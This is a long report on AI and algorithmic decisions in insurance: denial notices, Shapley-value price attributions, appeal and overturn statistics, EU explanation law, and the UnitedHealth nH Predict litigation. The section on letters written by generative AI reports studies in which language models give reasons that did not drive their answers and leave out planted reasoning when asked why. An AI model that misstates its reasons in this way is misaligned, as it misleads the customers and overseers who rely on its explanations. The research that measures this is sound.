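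When Medicare Advantage plans deny coverage, they must give specific reasons in a readable form. CMS also instructs them to explain what information they would need to approve it. But when a plan ends a nursing-home stay, the first notice gives only the last covered day and instructions for appealing. According to CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC*, the patient gets a detailed explanation only if she requests a fast review, so she has to contest the decision before she learns the reasons for it.

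| Federal notice | That AI was used | Why | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Not required | Only the source of the report and the factors behind any credit score | How to dispute errors in the report |
| ERISA and Affordable Care Act | Not required | Specific reasons, plus any internal rule, at least on request | Missing information and why the plan needs it |
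| Medicare Advantage denial | Not required | Specific reasons and the coverage rule | Information needed for approval |
| Medicare Advantage, end of a stay | Not required | Only after a request for fast review | Not in the first notice |

(The entry on missing information follows Boston University's *Notice of Claim Decision*, which lists what one employer plan's notices contain.) None of these federal rules requires insurers to disclose that they used AI. Colorado's SB 26-189 will require such notices from other companies but exempts most insurers. None of the four notices covers car or home claims, although state claims laws generally require a reasonable explanation of a denial.

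### Computing the reasons for a price

To give reasons for a price, an insurer first has to divide the price among the rating factors. Suppose the base premium is $1,000, and Dana's credit record multiplies it by 1.2 and her territory by 1.5. She pays $1,800, which is $800 above the base. How much of the $800 comes from her credit record depends on which factor the insurer applies first:

| Order | Credit adds | Territory adds | Total |
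|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, then territory | $200 | $600 | $800 |
| Territory, then credit | $300 | $500 | $800 |
| Average (Shapley values) | $250 | $550 | $800 |

Neither order is more correct than the other. Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging a factor's contribution over every possible order. For factor i out of n factors, the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], added up over all sets S of the other factors

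Here v(S) is the premium when the factors in S have Dana's values and the rest stay at the base, and |S| is the number of factors in S. With two factors, both weights are one half, so credit contributes ½ × ($1,200 − $1,000) + ½ × ($1,800 − $1,500) = $250. Ten factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so analysts use software with shortcuts or approximations. The insurer can then rank the contributions and turn the largest into standard phrases, called reason codes, such as "territory" or "length of credit history".

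The result also depends on whom the insurer compares Dana with. The base premium assumes neutral credit. If the best customers get a credit multiplier of 0.8, a comparison with them starts at $800, and the $1,000 gap splits into $500 for credit and $500 for territory. Her price is the same, but the amount due to credit has doubled. An insurer should therefore state in the notice whom it used for comparison.

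Shapley values don't measure what Dana could save by changing one factor. If her credit became neutral, her premium would fall from $1,800 to $1,500, a saving of $300, but the Shapley value for credit is $250. If she moved to a neutral territory instead, she would save $600, but the Shapley value for territory is $550. The two savings add up to $900, more than the whole surcharge, because each is calculated with the other factor unchanged. To tell her how a change would affect her price, the insurer has to rerun the model with the changed facts.

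### Correct reasons that justify nothing

An attribution can describe the model perfectly without establishing whether the price is fair. "Territory adds $550" doesn't show that drivers in Dana's area cost more to insure. In the earlier ZIP code example, an attribution would correctly assign the whole $220 difference to the ZIP code, but it wouldn't reveal that $120 of it came from group membership.

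An explanation can accurately give the reason for a decision even when the data behind it is wrong. If the software assessed the neighbor's roof by mistake, an attribution will still correctly report that the roof raised the premium. Only the homeowner can tell that it is the wrong roof, and only if the notice describes it. Likewise, mismatched billing codes can be the true reason an insurer denied a test that the patient needed.

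The insurer can justify a price only with evidence that the factor it used predicts losses and that its data about the customer is right. For a denial, it needs the patient's record and a coverage rule that fits her case.

### Letters written by generative AI

Insurers can also have generative AI write the reasons, which adds another source of error because explanations that read well can still be incomplete or unsound. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not.

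In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues measured how often the factors an AI model states are the ones that matter. They gave models 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 facts, and asked them to choose one of 13 financial advisors and name the three facts that most influenced the choice. They then changed one fact at a time and recorded how often the recommendation changed. In 57.6% of responses, a fact the model had not named mattered more than at least one of the three it had named.

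The rate was lower, at 25.8%, in their other task, rating risky prompts. It may also be somewhat inflated because the researchers tried each change only three times and compared the strongest of 15 unnamed facts with the weakest named one. Even so, an insurer that relied on such a list would often give customers the wrong main reasons.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results. Five AI models predicted how another model would answer slightly altered cases, such as one where a heart patient's age was changed. Seeing that model's explanation of its original answer removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on which model wrote the explanation. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, so explanations that are informative on average can still mislead a particular customer.

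Asking a model afterward for its reasons may not reveal them. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into the written reasoning of three open models, for instance telling them to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists. The models usually complied. When the researchers asked why Einstein was missing, the answers mentioned the inserted reason in 14% to 71% of cases if it was plausible, but in only 1% to 18% if it was hateful. The planted reasons are artificial, but using them meant the researchers knew the true cause.

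A more likely use of a language model is to explain a denial produced by fixed rules. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested 20 models on this task, using rules for software access and for US benefits such as food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing for two separate reasons: its assets were too high, and it owned a suitable home. One model's explanation mentioned only the assets. A family that acted on it would reduce its assets, reapply and be denied again.

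When a denial had several reasons, the strongest models' explanations named enough to make approval possible in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest models. When there were four or more separate reasons, the strongest models averaged 84%. Asking the models for every reason raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for all those that had much room to improve. When the researcher instead gave three of the smaller models the full list of reasons from the rule system, their explanations were sufficient 95% of the time on average.

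This test is generous because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even if the explanation does not suggest that change. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, their specific advice worked in only 8% to 56% of cases.

The usual quality check, whether the stated reasons are correct, also fails to identify unhelpful explanations. AI reviewers rated the reasons as correct in 84% to 89% of the explanations, with little difference between those that would help an applicant and those that wouldn't. An insurer that checks its letters only for accuracy could miss the same problem. For example, if a claim lacks both prior authorization and an accepted diagnosis code, a letter that mentions only the code is accurate, but a claim resubmitted with the right code will fail again because it still lacks authorization.

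### European law and the explainer

European law gives people a broader right to an explanation, but mainly for decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The company must also tell the person that it makes automated decisions, which none of the US federal notices above has to disclose.

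A company might try to avoid these duties by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, a German firm, calculates credit scores for banks. After a bank turned a woman down, SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions. But a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it, so the firm that calculates the score has to explain it.

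In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, although information she later received suggested her credit was very good. The court ruled that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Under that approach, Dana's insurer would tell her that she would pay $1,500 with neutral credit.

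Both cases concern credit scores, but the reasoning would probably also cover a vendor whose fraud or risk score largely determines an insurer's decision. An insurer whose employees really decide each case can still argue that Article 22 does not apply, though the argument is weaker if those employees almost always follow the score.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

These laws assume that people who get an explanation can use it to find mistakes. The experimental evidence is mixed even for people with training. The hospital clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did little better when using a biased model if they could see what it had relied on. In a 2021 experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated apartment prices with help from a model, and those who could see how it worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because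 the detail overloaded them.

Unlike these participants, customers know their own circumstances. That knowledge helps them only if the letter is complete and correct, and many letters are not. In 2018 the inspector general of the US health department reported that Medicare's auditors had cited 45% of the Medicare Advantage contracts they audited in 2015 for denial letters with incomplete or incorrect information. That is a share of contracts, and the share of faulty letters could be much lower. The figure also predates the current forms and most generative AI.

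An insurer could test whether better denial letters help patients spot errors by sending two versions at random and having independent physicians review a sample of the denials. An audit of the letters alone can't show this. The important result is the share of wrong denials that patients contest. But if a clearer letter doubles challenges to correct and incorrect denials alike, it has made patients more likely to contest a denial but no better at spotting mistakes.

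### Trade secrets and gaming

A useful explanation rarely requires revealing a model's formula. US credit law, for example, requires disclosure of the main factors behind a score but lets the formula stay secret. Companies, including SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet, have objected that explanations reveal trade secrets, and a company that has spent years building a model could be harmed if a rival copied it. Even so, the Department of Labor does not let plans withhold a vendor's rule from a patient whose claim was denied under it. In Europe, a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

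The other objection is that people will game the system once they know the rules. Arunkumar accepts this for software security, where a full list of reasons helps an attacker, but argues that for benefits the harm of repeated denials matters more. Insurance includes both situations. A fraud ring that learned exactly which patterns trigger an investigation could avoid them, so an insurer has good grounds to keep those details from claimants and show them only to regulators. But a patient who gets an X-ray after learning that her plan requires one before a scan isn't gaming the system.

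In pricing, gaming is a problem mainly when a factor predicts risk without affecting it. Some customers who learn that a newer roof lowers the premium will replace their roofs and have fewer leaks. But if customers learn that applying at 3 a.m. raises the premium, they will apply at noon instead, which doesn't reduce their risk. The objection that explanations allow gaming is therefore strongest for the factors that are hardest to justify to customers.

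### What to put in the notice

The evidence is strongest for giving every reason that would be enough on its own to cause the denial, and for taking those reasons from the system that made the decision. Arunkumar's tests support both, though they measured whether a change by the applicant could work, not whether real applicants would make it. A language model can still put the reasons into plain words if someone checks that none are missing.

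The notice should probably also name the facts the insurer used and any documents it lacks. Some Medicare Advantage plans have asked for documents they already had, an error a doctor's office can correct quickly if the notice names the document. Before suggesting a change, an insurer should rerun the case with that change to confirm that it would alter the decision.

Telling customers that AI was used has the least support as a way to find errors, because it gives them nothing to check. It may still help a lawyer or regulator looking for a pattern across many cases. Shapley values are useful for ranking the reasons for a decision, but most customers would find a recalculated price more useful.

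Dana's notice could fit in a few lines. It would state that she pays $1,800, that a credit report from a named agency raised the price, and that the insurer's records show her car parked overnight at a particular address. With neutral credit, she would pay $1,500. If the address is wrong, she can see that at once.

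## Appeals and what they reveal about errors

A customer who knows why her insurer refused her can challenge the decision, and an appeal may correct a mistake in her case. Critics and regulators also use the results of appeals to judge how often insurers are wrong, though the results are much weaker evidence of this than the headline figures suggest.

### Where a customer can appeal

| Decision | Who reviews it | Time to file | Time to decide |
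|---|---|---|---|
| Private health plan, internal appeal | The plan | 180 days | 30 days before care, 60 days after it, 72 hours if urgent |
| Private health plan, external review | An independent organization | Four months | 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Medicare Advantage, refused request | The plan, then an independent reviewer | 65 days | 30 days at each stage, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Medicare Advantage, end of a nursing-home stay | An independent organization | By noon the day before coverage ends | The day after it has the records |
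| Auto, home or individual life claim | No standard appeal | Varies | Varies |

A private health plan must not let the person who denied a claim decide the internal appeal. If the plan upholds a denial that involved medical judgment, the patient can ask for an external review, and the result binds the plan. A Medicare Advantage plan that upholds its refusal must send the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient does not have to ask.

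A patient who appeals the end of a nursing-home stay on time bypasses the plan. The appeal goes to a quality improvement organization (QIO), an independent body under contract to Medicare, according to CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*. Medicare's page *Your right to a fast appeal* gives a noon deadline, so with the usual two days' notice, the patient has about a day to act.

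If she loses, she can ask the QIO to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth, the patients' lawyers cite a hospital executive's estimate that appeals can take up to two and a half years. (Insurers also argue that patients must finish this process before they sue.)

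Dana has fewer options if her car insurer refuses to pay for the dent. She can ask the company to reconsider, or complain to the state insurance department, which checks whether the insurer followed the law and the policy but usually won't settle a dispute about facts. Many auto and home policies also allow an appraisal, in which each side names an appraiser and the two appraisers choose an umpire. Any two of the three can set the value of the damage, but they can't decide whether the policy covers it. Dana would pay her own appraiser and half the umpire's fee, which together could easily cost more than repairing the dent.

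Life insurance claims have no such procedure. If the policy comes through an employer, ERISA usually gives the beneficiary at least 60 days to appeal to the plan. Otherwise, the beneficiary can complain or sue. An applicant who is refused coverage or charged more usually has no appeal beyond correcting errors in a consumer report.

### How often people appeal and win

KFF, a nonprofit health policy research group, analyzes the figures that health insurers give the government. The table combines its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The second report covers individual policies sold on HealthCare.gov. The overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that the insurer reversed at least in part.

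| | Decisions | Denials | Share of denials appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 52.8 million | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 451 million | 85 million (19%) | 0.3% | 34% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 260,986 | 72,029 (27.6%) | 6.4% | 28.7% |

KFF reports that HealthCare.gov insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, but its counts work out to 63%, so the overturn rate may be slightly higher. External reviews were even rarer than appeals to insurers. HealthCare.gov customers requested at least 5,881 in 2024, about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld.

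A federal rule also required many health insurers to post their 2025 prior authorization figures on their own websites by March 31, 2026. KFF collected the figures from 14 large companies for *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

| Non-urgent prior authorization requests, 2025 | Denied | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
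| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 18% | 43% |

The newer Medicare Advantage figure, 67%, covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrollment, not by the number of appeals. The drop from 80.7% therefore does not show that plans became stricter on appeal.

The rule requires only percentages, so an insurer that reports a 0% overturn rate may have rejected every appeal or received none. In its July 2026 reporting template, CMS recommends adding counts, and a rule that CMS (2026) proposed in April would require them, though not for each type of service.

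Overturn rates also vary widely between companies. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of the Medicare Advantage denials that patients appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene may deny too many sound requests, or it may be more willing to correct its mistakes, and the rate alone can't show which.

In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage companies denied 12% of requests for nursing-home admission, according to the inspector general's office (HHS OIG). Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of those denials and won 95% of the appeals, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that the contractor naviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of those, and that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that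 patients appealed.

### The denials nobody appeals

An overturn rate covers only the denials that patients appeal, so a rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of all denials are wrong. For example, an insurer might issue 80,000 denials in a year, of which patients appeal 8,000 and the insurer reverses 6,400. If every appeal reached the right answer, 6,400 of the appealed denials were wrong and 1,600 were right, but nobody has examined the other 72,000.

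- If all 72,000 were right, the error rate is 6,400 ÷ 80,000, or 8%.
- If all 72,000 were wrong, it is (6,400 + 72,000) ÷ 80,000, or 98%.

The actual figures give ranges that are just as wide. By the same calculation, between 9% and 98% of Medicare Advantage's prior authorization denials in 2024 were wrong. For denied HealthCare.gov claims, the range is 0.1% to 99.8%.

People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case or a doctor's office willing to help. That would make the true error rate lower than the overturn rate, but appeals data can't show how much lower.

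Reviewing a random sample of the unappealed denials can show roughly how many were wrong. If independent physicians re-examine 400 of the 72,000 and find that 120 (30%) were wrong, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 400), or about 4.5 percentage points. At that rate, 21,600 of the 72,000 were wrong. Adding the 6,400 denials reversed on appeal gives 28,000, or 35% of all denials, with a margin of error of about four points.

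The share of appealed denials that insurers reverse can be much higher than the share of all denials that are wrong. In 2019, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed, according to KFF, but the inspector general's case review found that only 13% of a random sample of that year's denials were wrong. These figures can both be right because patients appealed just 7.5% of denials that year.

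### Why a reversal may not mean an error

A denial reversed on appeal may have been correct when it was made, although the calculation so far treats it as wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked required documents. If a doctor requests a scan without sending the X-ray result that the plan requires, the plan can correctly refuse. If she sends the result with the appeal, the plan can correctly approve the scan, even though the patient's need for it hasn't changed.

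An insurer may also give in because defending a denial costs more than paying the claim. The patients' lawyers allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when a case reaches a judge, which the company denies.

If 2,000 of the 6,400 reversals in the example depended on new evidence, the lowest possible error rate falls from 8% to 5.5%, and the estimate from the random sample falls from 35% to 32.5%. Insurers could find out how many reversals depended on new evidence by recording, for each one, whether the deciding document was new. They should also record whether they already had that document, as some plans did.

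An upheld denial may be wrong too, especially if the insurer reviews its own decision using the same criteria. KFF cites a study of four states in which external reviewers overturned almost half of all the denials they considered, and 30% of those for cancer genetic tests. Patients usually reach external review only after the insurer has upheld the denial, so many internal appeals evidently failed to correct mistakes.

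### The 90% error rate alleged against nH Predict

The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that the company knows nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026) noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that social media posts were still spreading the figure as breaking news in September 2026.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* bases the number on reversals, alleging "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of denials are overturned in internal appeals or by administrative law judges. That phrase means that the plaintiffs' lawyers believe the allegation but lack firsthand knowledge. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and suggests that the figure comes from data on the whole market.

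The 90% is an overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The lawyers also say that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a number they take from KFF's 2021 data on marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. If both numbers were right, appeals would have exposed errors in 0.18% of denials and nobody would have checked 99.8% of them, so the true error rate could be almost anything.

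Even a reliable error rate for denials would not be nH Predict's error rate, because the tool also makes predictions for patients whose coverage never ends early. In a hypothetical 1,000 predictions, staff might end coverage early in 100 cases. If ten of those patients appeal and nine win, the overturn rate is 90%. But the appeals have revealed nine wrong decisions among 1,000 predictions, and staff may have caused some of those.

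The inspector general's 97% figure for naviHealth is weak evidence for the allegation because it covers refused admissions in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization reviews in May 2023. Most of the plaintiffs lost coverage during a stay, and patients win that kind of appeal much less often. Acentra Health, the QIO for 29 states, sided with Medicare Advantage patients in 48% of such cases, according to the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026). Among the plaintiffs, Glennette Kell won one appeal and lost the next, and Carol Clemens lost hers.

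The 90% figure should therefore not be quoted as an error rate. UnitedHealth's denial doesn't establish that the tool is accurate either.

### Why so few people appeal

Many people don't know that they can appeal beyond the insurer. In a 2023 survey cited by KFF, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they had no such right. Among marketplace customers, 34% knew of the right. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year filed a formal appeal.

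Some people have little reason to appeal a denial because the clinic can often correct the bill and send it again. Administrative problems, such as duplicate bills and missing information, made up 25% of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for denials in 2024, compared with 5% for medical necessity. KFF does not count a claim as denied if the insurer pays it after resubmission.

Data in *Variation in medical claim denials* suggest that providers get many denials reversed this way. For doctors' services in Medicare Advantage, the initial denial rate was 10.5%, and insurers later reversed 60.8% of those denials, leaving a final rate of 4.1%. For hospital stays, the denial rate fell from 20.0% to 8.3%. The reversal rate is a share of all initial denials, not only appealed ones, and the reversals probably include many corrected bills.

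Appealing also takes effort that may not be worth it. A patient with a $350 bill may reasonably decide against spending hours on records and phone calls. A nursing home patient has more money at stake, but she is ill and, if she loses, may have to pay for any days she stays. One facility charged Carol Clemens about $372 a day.

A successful appeal can also extend coverage only briefly. UnitedHealth sent Glennette Kell a second denial the day before the reviewer granted her first appeal. Her lawyers allege that the company orders a new denial after every successful appeal to wear patients down, which UnitedHealth denies. Plans can have good reasons to review a stay again, because patients recover. But according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), the head of one nursing-home chain said he had helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time".

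Appeals are nonetheless becoming more common. Whitley reports in *Navigating the Medicare Beneficiary Appeals Process with the BFCC-QIO* that Acentra's appeal volume has risen 198% since August 2019, mostly because of nursing-home cases, while the number of people on Medicare has grown 10%.

Federal data do not break appeals down by patient, so whether poor, minority or very sick patients appeal less often is largely unknown. *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* covers 453 admissions to one nursing facility. Forty-seven patients appealed their discharge, and 11 won. Seven of the 47 were Black and nine were Asian, too few to show a national pattern.

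Denial rates themselves differ by income and race. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found that insurers denied 2.11% of preventive care claims from households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% from those earning at least $100,000. The rate was 1.13% for white patients, 2.04% for Black patients, 2.44% for Hispanic patients and 2.72% for Asian patients. If every group appealed and won at the same rate, the lowest-income households would still have about twice as many uncorrected denials per claim as the highest-income households.

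Insurers could in principle use past claims to predict who will not appeal. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, law professor Jennifer Oliva worries that insurers could use AI to pick out expensive patients who are unlikely to appeal or to survive the process. There is no public evidence that any insurer does this, although UnitedHealthcare discussed flagging denials likely to lead to appeals.

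### Appeals written by AI

AI can do much of the paperwork for appealing a denial. One free service uses AI to read the denial letter, the patient's policy and medical research, then draft an appeal, according to Kiowa County Press' *AI vs. AI*. The company Claimable also sends the finished letter to the insurer, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

Claimable says more than 80% of its appeals succeed, and another service, Counterforce Health, reports a rate of 70% to 75%. The companies measured these rates themselves, and IntuitionLabs, the software firm that compiled them, advises readers to treat them as marketing claims. No independent count of users or outcomes appears to be public.

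Even if the rates are accurate, they don't show that AI improves anyone's chances. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of all appealed denials in 2024, so a service with mostly Medicare Advantage customers could reach 80% without improving on an ordinary letter. An 80% success rate among HealthCare.gov customers, who usually win about a third of their appeals, would be more impressive. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give the tool to a random half of patients with similar denials and compare how many in each half get covered.

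In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) graded letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote for 29 kidney-care scenarios. They judged whether the letters were correct and well reasoned, but not whether an insurer would approve the requests.

The tools may help most by getting more people to appeal. In the earlier example, suppose appeals rise from 8,000 to 40,000 and the insurer reverses 24,000. The original denials are the same, but the overturn rate falls from 80% to 60%, which might look like an improvement in the insurer's decisions. Another 17,600 patients get their denials reversed. The range of possible error rates also narrows, from 8%–98% to 30%–80%.

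The insurer would then have five times as many appeals to answer and would probably use software to sort them. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) proposes models that predict whether an appeal deserves to succeed, which could help administrators prioritize cases and regulators audit the results. An insurer could use such a model to approve strong appeals within minutes, or to reject weak-looking ones without reading them properly.

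Stanford researchers have warned of an "AI arms race" between insurers and health care providers, according to Becker's *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. Faster software on both sides won't correct a denial if the insurer checks the appeal against the same faulty summary or rule that caused it. Someone has to go back to the original records to correct it.

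### Finding errors without waiting for appeals

In the original example, about 28,000 denials are wrong and appeals correct 6,400 of them. An insurer has other ways to find the remaining 21,600:

| Check | Cases reviewed | Wrong denials corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 8,000 | 6,400 |
| Random audit | 400 | 120 |
| Automatic re-review of every unappealed denial | 72,000 | 17,280, if reviewers catch 80% |
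| Correction of everyone affected by one fault | All denials that involve the fault | 10,800, if it caused half the remaining errors |

Automatic re-review corrects the most errors but is also the most expensive option. At $25 for a ten-minute review, reviewing all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 a second time would have cost about $100 million, or roughly $3 per member, though complex cases would take longer.

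Medicare Advantage already has a limited version of this, since denials that a plan upholds go to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this review may encourage plans to check appealed denials more carefully and may help explain why they reverse more of them than Medicaid or marketplace plans do. A high overturn rate can therefore partly reflect a better appeals system.

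Random audits are cheap, and a sample of 400 denials is about as precise for a population of four million as for one of 72,000. An audit helps few patients directly, but it can show where to look next if the insurer samples each tool and type of care separately. Regulators would need better data to do the same. HHS OIG recommends that CMS regularly collect records of individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor that handled each request.

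When one fault causes many errors, the insurer can correct them all. Suppose a list like the one in Cigna's PxDx omits a valid pair of codes, and the insurer wrongly denies 5,000 claims of $350 each. If 50 patients appeal and win, the insurer pays them $17,500 and keeps more than $1.7 million that it owes the others. To fix this, it would have to add the missing pair, find every claim denied because of the omission and pay them all.

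Appeals don't require an insurer to look for similar errors in other cases. A Medicare appeal reviewer can restore one patient's coverage but, as the plaintiffs' lawyers point out, can't order the insurer to stop using a tool. The insurer can trace similar cases itself if it records which rule or model version contributed to each denial. For nursing-home stays, it would have to reopen each denial linked to a faulty prediction and have a physician decide from the patient's records, rather than reverse them all, because patients' needs differ.

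## What lawsuits over algorithmic denials have established

A successful appeal restores coverage for one patient. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, can challenge how an insurer handles all its denials, and the court can make the company hand over internal records. The main cases differ in how far they have got:

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Main result | Kind of result |
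|---|---|---|---|
| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* | nH Predict replaced physicians' decisions | Two contract claims may proceed | Procedural ruling |
| *Barrows v. Humana* | Humana hid its use of AI from members | Contract, fraud and related claims may proceed | Procedural ruling |
| *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* | Doctors signed PxDx denials in batches | Part of the case may proceed | Procedural ruling |
| *Huskey v. State Farm* | Black homeowners faced more delay and paperwork | One fair housing claim may proceed | Procedural ruling |
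| *Drummond v. Progressive* | Software undervalued wrecked cars | Customers may not sue as a class | Procedural ruling |
| *Wit v. United Behavioral Health* | Coverage guidelines were too strict (no AI) | A judge ruled for patients, and an appeals court reversed part of the ruling | Finding after trial |

A procedural ruling decides only whether a claim or a class can continue. When an insurer asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so a ruling in their favor doesn't confirm that the insurer did what they allege. The three AI cases against health insurers were all still pending in late September 2026, according to Potter, and none had reached trial.

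### Going to court before the appeals end

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. After UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation, his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. In their amended complaint, they make seven claims under state law and seek damages and an order against the company's practices.

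UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the patients had not finished Medicare's appeals process. A patient normally needs a final decision from the last of its four levels before suing over Medicare benefits. The patients argued that this rule did not apply because they were challenging how UnitedHealth made its decisions. Judge John Tunheim rejected that argument in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) because the patients were ultimately objecting to the loss of coverage.

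The judge let the patients sue UnitedHealth before finishing their appeals, because patients who stop treatment while they appeal may get worse or die, and a later payment can't undo that. He also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that finishing the appeals was practically impossible. The patients allege, and the company denies, that UnitedHealth answers each successful appeal with a new denial and pays the few cases that get near the end. If that is true, hardly anyone would ever receive the final decision that a court normally requires.

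The waiver could be overturned on appeal. Courts traditionally also ask whether a claim is separate from the claim for benefits, and Tunheim found that this one was not. He noted that appeals courts disagree about whether a patient must meet every condition for a waiver. Without a waiver, though, an insurer could avoid court review of its methods by paying the few patients who persist.

### Why only the contract claims survived

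UnitedHealth's other argument was preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law. In Medicare Advantage, federal standards once overrode state rules only when the two were inconsistent, but Congress removed that limit in 2003. Tunheim held that the broader wording also covers claims based on court-made law, such as contract claims, if they regulate the same subject as a federal standard or frustrate its purpose. He then looked at what the court would have to decide for each claim.

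| Claim | What the court would have to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise about who makes decisions | May proceed |
| Breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing | The same | May proceed |
| Unjust enrichment | Which medical payments UnitedHealth owed | Dismissed |
| Insurance bad faith | Whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict, were reasonable | Dismissed |
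| Three claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California insurance and competition laws | Whether UnitedHealth used reasonable standards to evaluate claims promptly and individually | Dismissed |

The Evidence of Coverage, which sets out the terms of a member's plan, promises that UnitedHealthcare's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The passage does not mention AI. A judge can compare that promise with what the company did without considering what Medicare covers. The other five claims would require the court to judge matters that federal rules already govern.

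The patients also argued that states may add detail to general federal standards. Tunheim replied that the federal rule on medical necessity already specifies what a plan must consider. The state laws would add only that the insurer's standards must be "reasonable".

Under this reasoning, Medicare Advantage patients in this court can sue a plan for breaking its own promise, but not for making an unreasonable decision. The insurer writes that promise, and if it disclosed in next year's Evidence of Coverage that software helps make decisions, new members would have a much weaker contract claim, although the federal rules on physician review would still apply. Tunheim later denied UnitedHealth permission to ask for reconsideration, but confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage.

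The wording of the promise may also help UnitedHealth at trial, because it mentions clinical staff as well as physicians, and the company's care coordinators could count as clinical staff. Evidence that coordinators actually made the decisions might show a breach of Medicare's rules but not a breach of contract. For the contract claim, the patients need evidence that staff had little freedom to depart from the software.

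### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

That evidence would have to come from discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant records and answer questions under oath. In August 2024, UnitedHealth persuaded the court to pause discovery while its motion to dismiss was pending. A year later, it asked the court to split discovery into two stages. In the first, the patients would have received only evidence about whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the eight named plaintiffs' cases. UnitedHealth would then have asked for judgment in its favor, and the patients could have sought wider records only if that request failed.

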